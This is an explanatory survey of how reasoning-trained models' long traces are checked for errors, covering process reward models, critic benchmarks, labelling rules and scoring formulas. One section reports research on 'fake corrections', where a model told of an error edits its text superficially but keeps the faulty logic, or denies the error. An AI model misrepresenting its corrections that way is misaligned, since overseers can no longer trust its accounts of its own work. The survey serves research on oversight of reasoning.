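# Finding errors in the long reasoning traces of other reasoning models

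## What does it mean to critique a reasoning trace?

A reasoning-trained model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made the approach well known. The written reasoning, or trace, can run to thousands of words and includes wrong turns, corrections and unnecessary checks.

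Critiquing a reasoning trace means reading it and identifying where it is wrong. Developers want models that can do this partly because a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. They often train new models on solutions from older ones, and keep every solution whose answer matches the key. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, ran a checking model over 674,000 mathematics items from a dataset that had been filtered this way, and it flagged 53,700. Human experts examined 50 of the flagged items and agreed with the model on 88% of them, which suggests that about 7% of the data contains flawed reasoning. Fifty is a small sample, but the estimate would still be 6% if the experts had agreed on only 75%.

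Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since a correct answer reached by luck earns the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, therefore want critiques that can feed into the reward, for example by marking where a defect occurred. A longer-term motive is oversight. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, expect that people will need automatic help to find mistakes in AI systems' reasoning as those systems approach or pass human ability.

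### Traces and written solutions

Here is a short invented trace. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or of 6.

> 1. Multiples of 4 up to 100: 100/4 = 25. Multiples of 6: 100/6 is 16 and a bit, so 16.
> 2. Some numbers are in both lists. Those are the multiples of 4 × 6 = 24, so 24, 48, 72, 96. That's 4 of them. Total 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
> 3. Wait, 12 is in both lists and it isn't a multiple of 24. The overlap is the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of those up to 96.
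> 4. So 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.
> 5. Let me double-check the 25. 4 × 25 = 100, yes, so 25 multiples of 4.
> 6. The answer is 33.

Each numbered line is a step, though in real traces a step is often a paragraph. Step 3 is a reflection, where the model re-examines something it wrote earlier. It leads to backtracking, in which the model drops the claim about 24 and continues differently. Step 5 is also a reflection, but it doesn't lead to any change. The mistake in step 2 is an unused error, because the final answer does not depend on it. Whether it should count against the trace depends on the labelling rules. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes rules for the steps that follow a mistake.

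After the trace, the model writes a tidy solution for the user. Here it might read, "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Eight numbers, the multiples of 12, are in both lists, so the total is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33." This solution omits the 24 and the needless check that were in the trace, so a critic that reads only the solution has no error to find.

Real traces are far more cluttered. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeltaBench, a benchmark of traces that people labelled section by section (a section is a group of consecutive steps that together do one sub-task). The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. Length adds to the difficulty. Wang and colleagues collected 1,920 traces that the open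 model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the problems in AIME 2026, an American school mathematics contest. The average trace had about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in roughly 154 steps.

The literature does not always distinguish the two kinds of text. Wang and colleagues also use "reasoning traces" for the material in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. But that material consists of written solutions, exam-style proofs requested from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 that average about 2,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues deliberately convert traces into solutions. A separate model keeps the steps that contribute to the answer and discards the trial and error, and the checker reads only the condensed version. Checking then takes less compute, but a summary can introduce faults of its own. For the audit of 674,000 items, they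 skipped this step and used the summaries already in the dataset, and 2 of the 50 flagged items were correct solutions with a gap that the summary had created.

### Critics and process reward models

Two kinds of model do the checking. One is the critic, a language model that reads the problem and the whole text and identifies where the text is wrong. A critic doesn't need special training. For example, Zheng and colleagues number the paragraphs of a solution and prompt a general model to return the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if it finds none.

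A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution for correctness. Given steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, it outputs scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes how these can serve both to detect errors and to steer another model towards better solutions. Turning the scores into a verdict requires a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. For the PRMs that output scores, Zheng and colleagues picked the cutoff that did best on their easiest problems. Doubting that such cutoffs would carry over to long traces, He and colleagues flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, regardless of how many are wrong.

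The meaning of a PRM's score depends on how the PRM was trained. Some developers label a training step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. As Pandit and colleagues point out, this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. The difference matters a good deal for traces. Step 2 of the invented example could earn a decent score this way, because a model that recovers from the mistake still reaches 33.

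The two kinds of checker have also become less distinct. *R-PRM* (2025) describes a PRM that writes an analysis before it scores. In one test case, a solution was supposed to check numbers in ascending order but skipped 19 and went straight to 23. Two ordinary PRMs gave the faulty step scores of 0.99 and 0.86. The PRM that wrote an analysis worked through the check for 19, found the mismatch and gave the step 0.05.

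### Three forms of the task

A critic can judge a reasoning trace as a whole, find its first error, or find every error. Judging the whole trace is the most forgiving task, because a critic that objects to the wrong line of a bad solution still gets credit for rejecting it. To find the first error, the critic must locate it exactly but doesn't have to assess anything after it. To find every error, the critic must label each step, and those labels also give the first error and the overall verdict.

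Hard2Verify uses all three forms on the same 200 solutions, so it shows how much the choice matters. GPT-5 scored 89.5 out of 100 at judging whole solutions, 85.8 at labelling every step and 69.7 at naming the first error (all in balanced F1, defined below). Its first-error score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues ignored its direct answer and took the earliest step it had marked wrong in the step-by-step task, but other models scored lower after the same change. A score for "error detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the critic had to answer.

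### How to score a critic

Suppose the task is to find every error, section by section. Each section is then wrong and flagged (a true positive, TP), correct but flagged (a false positive, FP), wrong but not flagged (a false negative, FN), or correct and not flagged (a true negative, TN). The counts of these four outcomes give three basic rates.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

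Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Specificity is the share of correct sections that it leaves alone. Papers usually combine two of these with a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{balanced } F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{recall} \cdot \text{specificity}}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}$$

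Macro-F1, the measure He and colleagues use, is the ordinary F1 computed for each trace and then averaged over the $N$ traces in the test:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{1,i}$$

Suppose a trace has 16 sections, the average in DeltaBench, and 3 of them are wrong. The critic flags 4 sections, and 2 of those flags are right. So TP = 2, FP = 2, FN = 1 and TN = 11. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 2/4, or 0.50, so F1 is 0.57. Specificity is 11/13, or 0.85, and balanced F1 is 0.75.

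The same critique therefore scores 0.57 or 0.75 depending on the formula. The scores differ because the two false alarms make up half of the critic's flags, which lowers precision a lot, but involve only 2 of the 13 correct sections, which lowers specificity only slightly. This gap tends to be wider when errors in a trace are rarer.

It also helps to know what a useless critic would score. If a critic flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals $p$, the share of sections that are wrong. Its F1 is then

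$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A critic that flags every section as wrong gets an F1 score of 0.32 when 3 of 16 sections are wrong, and 2/3 when half are wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) works through the second case for medical notes. The critic's balanced F1 is zero because its specificity is zero.

| Critic, on 16 sections with 3 wrong | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Balanced F1 |
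|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 4, of which 2 are wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tosses a coin (expected counts) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The coin scores lower than the critic that flags everything under ordinary F1, but much higher under balanced F1. On traces like this one, neither an F1 of 0.3 nor a balanced F1 of 0.5 is evidence of skill. Some papers, such as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), instead report balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and specificity. The coin and both of the extreme critics score 0.5 on that measure.

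Over-flagging happens in practice. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports two samples on which its detector reached a recall of 1.00 but a precision below 0.1, which limits F1 to about 0.18. According to the paper, a typical cause is that the detector wrongly flags one early statement and then flags the long run of steps that depend on it.

Two papers can use the same formula but different counting rules. Wang and colleagues scored one set of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on DeltaBench in several ways. Balanced F1 was 58.4 and macro-F1 was 43.4. Ordinary F1, with all sections pooled, was 25.8 by their own count and 44.9 by DeltaBench's rules, which discard any flag beyond the last annotated section. Most of the gap between 25.8 and 43.4 therefore seems to come from that rule, and very little from averaging over traces.

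### ProcessBench, the earlier test

Before anyone had built a benchmark from long traces, the standard test was ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and none of these models was trained to produce long reasoning. The solutions are short, averaging between 264 and 759 tokens depending on the source of the problems. The critic must identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none.

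In one of the solutions, the task is to find the angle $n$ between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. The right response is to identify the step with the false identity. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct: if a solution miscalculates x as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not lead to the right answer. At least three experts had to agree on each label, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree.

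The labels confirmed that a solution can reach the right answer with bad reasoning. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error in the grade-school set, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets.

ProcessBench's "F1" is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the flawed solutions and accuracy on the flawless ones. Pandit and colleagues note that this is the same as balanced F1, except that a flawed solution counts only if the critic names the exact step. Lenient critics score poorly on this measure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every flawless grade-school solution but located only 15.5% of the errors in the flawed ones, so it scored 26.8. In the first round of results, OpenAI's o1-mini led with 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. The PRMs that other groups had published scored between 26.6 and 42.1.

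A year later, the problem of detecting whether a solution contained an error was close to solved. Wu and colleagues found in December 2025 that most of the strong open models could do this on ProcessBench with an F1 above 90, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reached 94.2. Naming the exact step was harder, and the best score was 80.3. These figures aren't comparable with the 87.9 for o1-mini, because Wu and colleagues compute F1 from precision and recall on the flawless solutions. Since 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions are flawless, a checker that approved every solution would score about 51 by that measure, which is still far below 94.2.

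Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores on ProcessBench to its solutions, which come from models without long reasoning that tend to make elementary mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that the problems have been public for years, so a critic may have been trained on them. High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder written solutions, let alone to raw traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, among the best results for a PRM, but only 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task on Hard2Verify.

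## What counts as an error in a trace that corrects itself?

Labelers usually stop at the first mistake in a reasoning trace. ProcessBench labels only the earliest wrong step, and developers who train PRMs have often either discarded the steps after it or assumed that they are all wrong. This was reasonable for older models, which rarely went back over their work, so one mistake usually invalidated the rest. Reasoning-trained models do go back over their work, so sound reasoning can resume after a mistake.

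In another invented trace, the task is to add the multiples of 3 up to 20, and the right answer is 63.

> 1. The multiples of 3 up to 20 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18.
> 2. That's 7 numbers.
> 3. Their average is (3 + 18)/2 = 10.5, so the sum is 7 × 10.5 = 73.5.
> 4. Wait, whole numbers can't add up to 73.5. Let me recount: 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18. That's 6 numbers, not 7.
> 5. So the sum is 6 × 10.5 = 63.
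> 6. Check another way: 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 3 × 20 = 60.
> 7. No, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 is 21, so it's 3 × 21 = 63. The answer is 63.

Step 2 miscounts, and step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong count. Step 4 finds the mistake. Step 6 then makes an unrelated mistake, which step 7 fixes. If every step from the first mistake onwards counts as wrong, steps 2 to 7 all get the label "wrong", including both corrections and the right answer. A PRM trained on such labels would give low scores to the steps that repaired the trace. If the labels stop at step 2 instead, they miss the mistake in step 6.

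*Beyond the First Error* tests whether existing PRMs have this problem. The team collected two sets of solutions that all reach the right answer. In one set every step is correct, while in the other the model makes a mistake and later corrects it. Three open PRMs then judged whether each solution was correct, with the following accuracy.

| PRM | Solutions without errors | Solutions with corrected errors |
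|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

All three PRMs did worse on the solutions that recover, two of them much worse. The reason is less clear, because the paper doesn't state how the team turned step scores into a verdict on the whole solution. If the team used the last step's score, as it did in its experiments on choosing between answers, the PRMs kept giving the reasoning low scores after the model had repaired it. If it used the lowest score, a PRM could fail this test by correctly giving the mistaken step a low score. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, since models probably make more mistakes on harder problems.

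### Error propagation and error cessation

The paper's remedy is a pair of rules for the steps that follow a mistake.

- **Error propagation.** If earlier steps are wrong, and the current step builds on them without correcting them or trying a new approach, the current step is wrong too.
- **Error cessation.** If earlier steps are wrong, but the current step corrects them or introduces a new approach that is free of errors, the current step is correct.

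In the trace above, these rules make steps 2, 3 and 6 wrong and the other four correct. Step 3 is wrong by propagation, although its multiplication is fine. Steps 4 and 7 end the errors before them, and step 5 is correct because it builds on the corrected count.

The paper also has a real example, in which a model must find the runner with the second-highest average speed. In step 5 of 11, the model calculates one runner's speed as 4/2.5 = 0.625, when it should be 1.6. It ranks the runners using the wrong figure in step 6, then reflects in steps 7 and 8 without finding the error. In step 8 it claims to recheck the division, but it calculates 2.5/4 = 0.625 instead and declares the calculations correct. It doesn't notice until step 9 that 4/2.5 can't be less than 1. OpenAI's o1, acting as the judge, labelled steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 correct. The example shows why a labeller can't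 assume that an error ends whenever the model says "let me double-check".

The team's prompt for its judge is slightly stricter than the rules in the paper. Under the prompt, the judge should mark a step wrong if it comes after an error and neither corrects that error nor brings a new idea. The prompt omits the paper's condition that the step must build on the error. Suppose that step 3 of the invented trace were two steps, one for the average and one for the multiplication. The average of 10.5 is right and doesn't depend on the count, so that step isn't wrong under the paper's rules, but a judge that followed the prompt literally would mark it wrong.

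The prompt also has a different rule for the last step, which is labelled "correct" if its answer matches the known answer and "wrong" otherwise. A trace that reaches the right answer by luck therefore ends with a step labelled correct, even if that step rests on an error.

### Rules that look ahead

Under propagation and cessation, a step's label depends only on that step and the ones before it. This suits a PRM, which can score each step as soon as the model has written it. Under other rules, later steps can change the label.

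Wu and colleagues instruct their checker to find the first wrong step, but to count a step as correct if the model later revises it accurately. If there are several revisions, only the last one matters. It should also accept a whole solution if its conclusions are right and at least one of its approaches is sound. The trace about multiples of 3 has no errors under this rule, because the model repairs both of its mistakes.

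Wu and colleagues stop at the first error because, they argue, later steps rest on faulty premises. That argument fails for raw traces under the older rule, but it works better if repaired mistakes don't count. The first error that counts is then one the model never repaired, so later steps are more likely to depend on it. Wu and colleagues' human annotators could also treat a step as "flawed but tolerable" if two or three sentences would fix it and it came before the first definite error.

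Wu and colleagues wrote these rules for their condensed solutions. To apply them to a raw trace, the checker would have to search everything after a step, possibly thousands of words, before deciding whether the step was wrong.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) divides mistakes by whether the model noticed them. The benchmark tests whether models can infer the best explanation for some evidence, such as the culprit in a detective story. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the numbered reasoning steps and marks a step as containing an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts its claim and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. It marks a step as containing backtracking if that is where the model explicitly recognises an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction.

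The prompt describes unresolved contradictions and backtracking as the same event, distinguished by whether the model noticed it. But the judge marks an unresolved contradiction at the step with the wrong claim and backtracking at the step with the correction. In the invented trace, the judge should report backtracking in steps 4 and 7 and no unresolved contradictions, so neither list contains the mistakes in steps 2 and 6.

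The wording of the trace also matters. If step 4 read only "There are 6 numbers", with no mention of the 7, the mathematics would be the same, but the model would not have acknowledged its mistake. Steps 2 and 3 would then both contain unresolved contradictions, because they conflict with the later count of 6 and sum of 63. If the trace had stopped at 73.5, the answer would be wrong, but the measure would not report an error because it finds only inconsistencies.

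Even so, Salimi and colleagues found more unresolved contradictions in chains that ended in a wrong answer, from the first steps onwards. These chains also had more backtracking around the middle than chains that ended in a correct answer. So models did not always recover from a mistake they had noticed, although harder problems may well cause both the backtracking and the wrong answers. The chains in these experiments are much shorter than typical raw traces, and the team checked only random samples of the judge's output, without measuring its accuracy systematically.

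### Scoring one critic under each rule

Suppose a critic reads the invented trace and flags steps 2 and 6, the two places where the model makes a new mistake. This is arguably the ideal critique, but its score still depends heavily on the labels.

| Labelling rule | Wrong steps | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the first mistake on | 2–7 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
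| Error propagation and cessation | 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wrong unless properly revised later | none | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contradicted later and never acknowledged | none | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| The same, if step 4 recounts silently | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Under the oldest rule, the critic appears to miss two thirds of the errors, but three of the four steps counted as misses are correct. Under propagation and cessation, it misses only step 3. Under the rules that don't count repaired mistakes as errors, both of its flags are false alarms. If the critic only had to name the first error, it would be right under the first two rules and wrong under the third, where the expected answer is that there is none.

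The best rule depends on the purpose of the critique. Someone who wants to know whether the final argument is sound can ignore a miscount in step 2 that the model fixed in step 4. For training, it is useful to know that step 2 was wrong and step 4 was good. Comparing critics across benchmarks is risky, because a critic that reports every slip will appear to raise false alarms on a benchmark that doesn't count corrected slips as errors.

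### Labels from sampled continuations

Labels based on sampled continuations can mark a wrong step as correct if the model recovers from it. In the version that *Beyond the First Error* examines, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Let $q$ be the chance that one continuation from a given step ends in the right answer. With eight continuations, the number the team used, the chance that the step gets the label "correct" is

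$$P(\text{labelled correct}) = 1 - (1-q)^8$$

Suppose the model recovers from a mistake one time in five. Then $q = 0.2$, and the wrong step gets the label "correct" 83% of the time. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a correct step from which the model succeeds only one time in ten gets the label "wrong" 43% of the time. A more capable model is better at recovering, so more wrong steps get the label "correct".

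The labels therefore depend on which model writes the continuations. The team had two models, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Llama 3.1-8B, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. Their labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and matched less often as solutions got longer. The method also needs a lot of computing. Labelling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

To see whether better labels make a better PRM, the team trained two on the same solutions, one with continuation labels and one with labels from a judge model that followed the new rules. Each PRM then chose the best of 64 candidate answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. When the Qwen model wrote the candidates, the PRM trained on continuation labels chose correctly on 76.0% of the problems, and the one trained on the judge's labels did so on 78.6%. When the Llama model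 wrote them, the figures were 43.6% and 51.8%. This supports the judge's labels, although picking a good answer is a different task from finding the wrong steps in a trace.

### A PRM trained on the new rules

The team's full training set has 1.7 million samples, taken from traces on problems from the MATH training set and from AIME contests between 1983 and 2023. The traces came from a Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples of long reasoning. The PRM trained on these samples has 7 billion parameters.

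It is unclear how much the labels after the first mistake help. The team trained a second PRM on the same solutions but dropped every step after the first error, and a third with the same cut but enough extra solutions to restore the number of labelled steps. When choosing among 64 answers on MATH500, the PRM with the full labels scored 79.2%, the second 78.0% and the third 79.2%. The third was slightly ahead with 16 or 32 answers. On AIME 2024 the PRM with the full labels did better, but the contest has only 30 problems and the difference was seven correct choices against five. The clearest benefit of the later labels is that each trace yields more training data.

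The more direct test uses 800 new solutions with a label for every step. The new PRM reached an F1 of 0.828, against 0.768 for the best existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The team counts correct steps as the positives, unlike in the F1 defined earlier, so a PRM that passed every step would score well. The team's "recall" is the share of correct steps that the PRM passes, which this report calls specificity.

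It is possible to estimate how well each PRM finds errors. Let $c$ be the share of all steps that are correct, $s$ the share of correct steps that the PRM passes, and $P$ the share of passed steps that are in fact correct. Then

$$\text{share of wrong steps caught} = 1 - \frac{c}{1-c}\, s\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

The paper doesn't give $c$, but its figures imply that $c$ is at most about 0.61. One PRM passed 99.4% of the correct steps, with a precision of 0.613. If $c$ were higher, that PRM would have passed more wrong steps than there were. The last column below assumes that $c$ is 0.61.

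| PRM | Correct steps passed | Precision on correct steps | F1 on correct steps | Wrong steps caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new rules | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.972 | 0.634 | 0.768 | 0.12 |
| Trained by the team on Math-Shepherd data | 0.994 | 0.613 | 0.758 | 0.02 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.523 | 0.91 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.351 | 0.936 | 0.512 | 0.96 |

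With that value of $c$, a checker that passed every step would earn an F1 of 0.76, and the best existing PRM barely beats that. Under the same assumption, the new PRM looks much better than its six-point gain suggests, because it catches most of the errors and still passes four fifths of the correct steps. But these estimates are sensitive to $c$. If only half of the steps were correct, the new PRM would catch 86% of the wrong ones and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would catch 44%.

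The test set also favours the new PRM. The test labels come partly from o1 and partly from people, who read o1's verdict and explanation for each step and decided whether both were reasonable. These reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The gap suggests that they were paying attention, but a plausible explanation can still persuade a reviewer to accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

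The new PRM was also trained on traces from the same model that wrote the test solutions, labelled by the same rules as the test. The other PRMs had learned different rules, so some of the difference in scores may reflect familiarity with the labelling rather than a better ability to find mistakes. A further experiment partly addresses this by using AIME 2024 answers from a different model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each PRM was given ten candidate answers per problem, of which at most two were correct. The new PRM picked a correct answer on 16 of the 30 problems, and the best of the others did so on 11.

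### Root errors and fake corrections

Propagation and cessation treat all wrong steps alike, whether the model made a new mistake or inherited an old one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, separate the two by arranging the errors in a trace as a set of trees, or "Forest of Errors". They start from a list of errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in order of appearance, which they obtain with the o1 labelling method from *Beyond the First Error*. A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how likely it is that an earlier error $e_i$ directly caused a later one $e_j$. If $s_{ij}$ is that rating, the parent of $e_j$ is the nearest earlier error with a rating of at least 4:

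$$\text{parent}(j) = \max\{\, i < j : s_{ij} \ge 4 \,\}$$

If no earlier error qualifies, $e_j$ is a root and starts a new tree. In the trace about multiples of 3, step 2 is a root, step 3 is its child because it reuses the 7, and step 6 is the root of a second tree. The critic that flagged steps 2 and 6 found both roots, so it would get full marks if each tree counted once.

The trees rely on a model's judgments about which errors caused others, but these seem fairly sound. On 500 pairs of errors, the model agreed with the experts 94% of the time about whether one error had caused the other. An individual expert agreed with the majority of the other experts about as often, 93% of the time.

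Jiang and colleagues used the trees to study what it takes to end an error. When they corrected an error in the middle of a tree but left its ancestor alone, the ancestor soon produced a new error in 84% of cases. When they corrected the root, the trees ended up with 58% fewer errors than when they left it alone. In the invented trace, changing 73.5 to 73 because a sum of whole numbers must be whole would correct an error in the middle but leave its ancestor, the count of 7, for the next step to use.

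Models also make corrections that fix nothing. To study these, Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces telling the model it had made an early error. They sorted its responses into three types. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it edits the text superficially but keeps the same faulty logic.

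The results depended on where in the trace the prompt came. Reasoning-trained models often reach an answer and then try the problem again in other ways. When the prompt came during the first attempt, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. When it came during later attempts, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals, which leaves about 5% for true corrections. These figures come from one fairly small model responding to a prompt, so they don't measure how often models make fake corrections unprompted.

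Later attempts rarely helped without such prompts either. Jiang and colleagues compared first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Setting aside the cases where both were right, the later solutions corrected a wrong first answer in 1% to 7% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 13% to 21%.

Fake corrections are awkward for every labelling rule. Suppose that step 4 of the invented trace recounts the numbers and gets 6, but step 5 still multiplies 7 by 10.5 and gets 73.5. Under propagation and cessation, step 4 is correct and step 5 is wrong, but a judge that took the recount as the end of the error might mark step 5 correct. Under the rule that excuses revised steps, the label for step 2 is unclear, because the model corrected the count and then ignored the correction. The rule about unresolved contradictions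 can even put the label on the wrong step. Step 5 contradicts the count in step 4 and the model never acknowledges the conflict, so step 4 is labelled as the error even though its count is right.

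## How are benchmarks built from long traces?

Applying any labelling rule to long traces is slow and expensive, because experts have to check thousands of words of working. He et al. did this for DeltaBench, released in February 2025. To reduce the work, some teams label a written solution or a summary instead of the trace. Others insert an error into a trace that seems correct, so they know where the error is. These shortcuts affect what a critic's score on the benchmark means.

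### Building DeltaBench

The questions come from public collections in four areas: mathematics, programming, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and general reasoning, which includes logic puzzles and questions from China's civil service exam. He and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left 17,510 questions. They tested six models without long reasoning on each question, used the success rate to measure difficulty, and sampled evenly across difficulty levels and subject categories.

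Three reasoning-trained models then wrote the traces: Alibaba's early open model QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The team checked the final answers automatically, by running programs against test cases and using a language model as a judge, with help from fixed rules in mathematics. Of 16,135 traces, 5,660 (35%) failed the check. The annotators worked on traces from this group to avoid spending time on flawless reasoning.

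To make the labelling manageable, the team cut each trace into steps at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group consecutive steps into sections. Annotators recorded whether each section tries a new strategy, helps to reach the right answer, contains an error, and contains a reflection, and whether any reflection is correct. For a section with an error, they also gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.

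In the earlier trace about multiples of 4 and 6, steps 1 and 2 might form a section with an error that starts at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 a section with a correct reflection. Step 5, which rechecks that 100/4 is 25, is also a correct reflection, but an annotator would probably call it useless. In practice, the filter would have removed this trace before anyone labelled it, because it ends with the right answer.

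The paper defines a wrong section only as one that contains an error. It doesn't specify whether a section counts as wrong if it merely builds on an earlier mistake, so it is unclear how closely the labels follow error propagation.

The annotators were 74 people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, computer science or one of the sciences. Three people labelled each trace, two more reviewed the labels, and five algorithm specialists made spot checks. Annotation cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 for the whole benchmark. If five people shared the $15, each got about $3 for checking some 3,000 words of reasoning, so they probably didn't spend long on it.

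The finished benchmark has 1,236 traces: 562 in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in science and 147 in general reasoning. They average 16 sections and 4,418 tokens, and range from 180 to 13,246 tokens.

### What the labels revealed about the traces

QwQ-32B-Preview had the most redundant reasoning of the three models, at 30% compared with an average of 27%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the least. DeepSeek-R1 also had the highest share of effective reflections. Reflection worked better in mathematics than in the other areas.

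The overall figure of 68% useless reflections probably overstates how often reflection fails, because a reflection counts as effective only if it leads to the right answer, and He and colleagues deliberately collected traces with wrong answers. They say their analysis also covers questions that the models answered correctly, but they don't give the proportion. Still, Jiang and colleagues, who didn't select for wrong answers, similarly found that later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one.

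The team also sorted the errors into 23 types under eight headings. The most common types varied by area.

| Area | Most common errors, as a share of all errors in that area |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning 25.3%, understanding 15.7%, calculation 15.4% |
| Programming | Reasoning 21.5%, formal 16.7%, understanding 12.6% |
| Science | Understanding 20.4%, knowledge 17.3%, reasoning 17.3% |
| General reasoning | Reasoning 43%, understanding 19% |

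A reasoning error is a flaw in the logic, an understanding error is a misreading of the question or of a concept, and a formal error is a wrong symbol or format.

The types of error also differed between models. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, whose main weakness was faulty reasoning (22.7%). These percentages don't show which model made more errors overall. The choice of models still affects what a benchmark tests, because a critic can check a calculation on its own but may have to follow much of the argument to find a flaw in the logic.

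### The effect of selecting faulty traces

DeltaBench selects traces with wrong answers, so it mostly leaves out flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer. Developers most need a critic for this kind of flawed reasoning, because checking against the answer key already catches wrong answers.

The selection also makes errors more common than they would be in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues had a panel of language models look for defects in their 1,920 traces from AIME 2026. The panel flagged an average of 4.86 defects per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. Since 80% of the answers were right, the overall average was about 1.8. Keeping only the traces with wrong answers would have made flagged defects nearly three times as common. Wang and colleagues didn't check these flags against human labels, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

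A critic's precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If $p$ is the share of sections that are wrong, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \cdot p}{\text{recall} \cdot p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

The critic in the first worked example had a recall of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.85. Its precision was 0.50 when 3 of 16 sections were wrong, but would be about 0.22 if only 1 in 16 were wrong. So a critic's precision and F1 are probably higher on DeltaBench than they would be on a random sample of traces from the same models.

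### Tests built from tidier text

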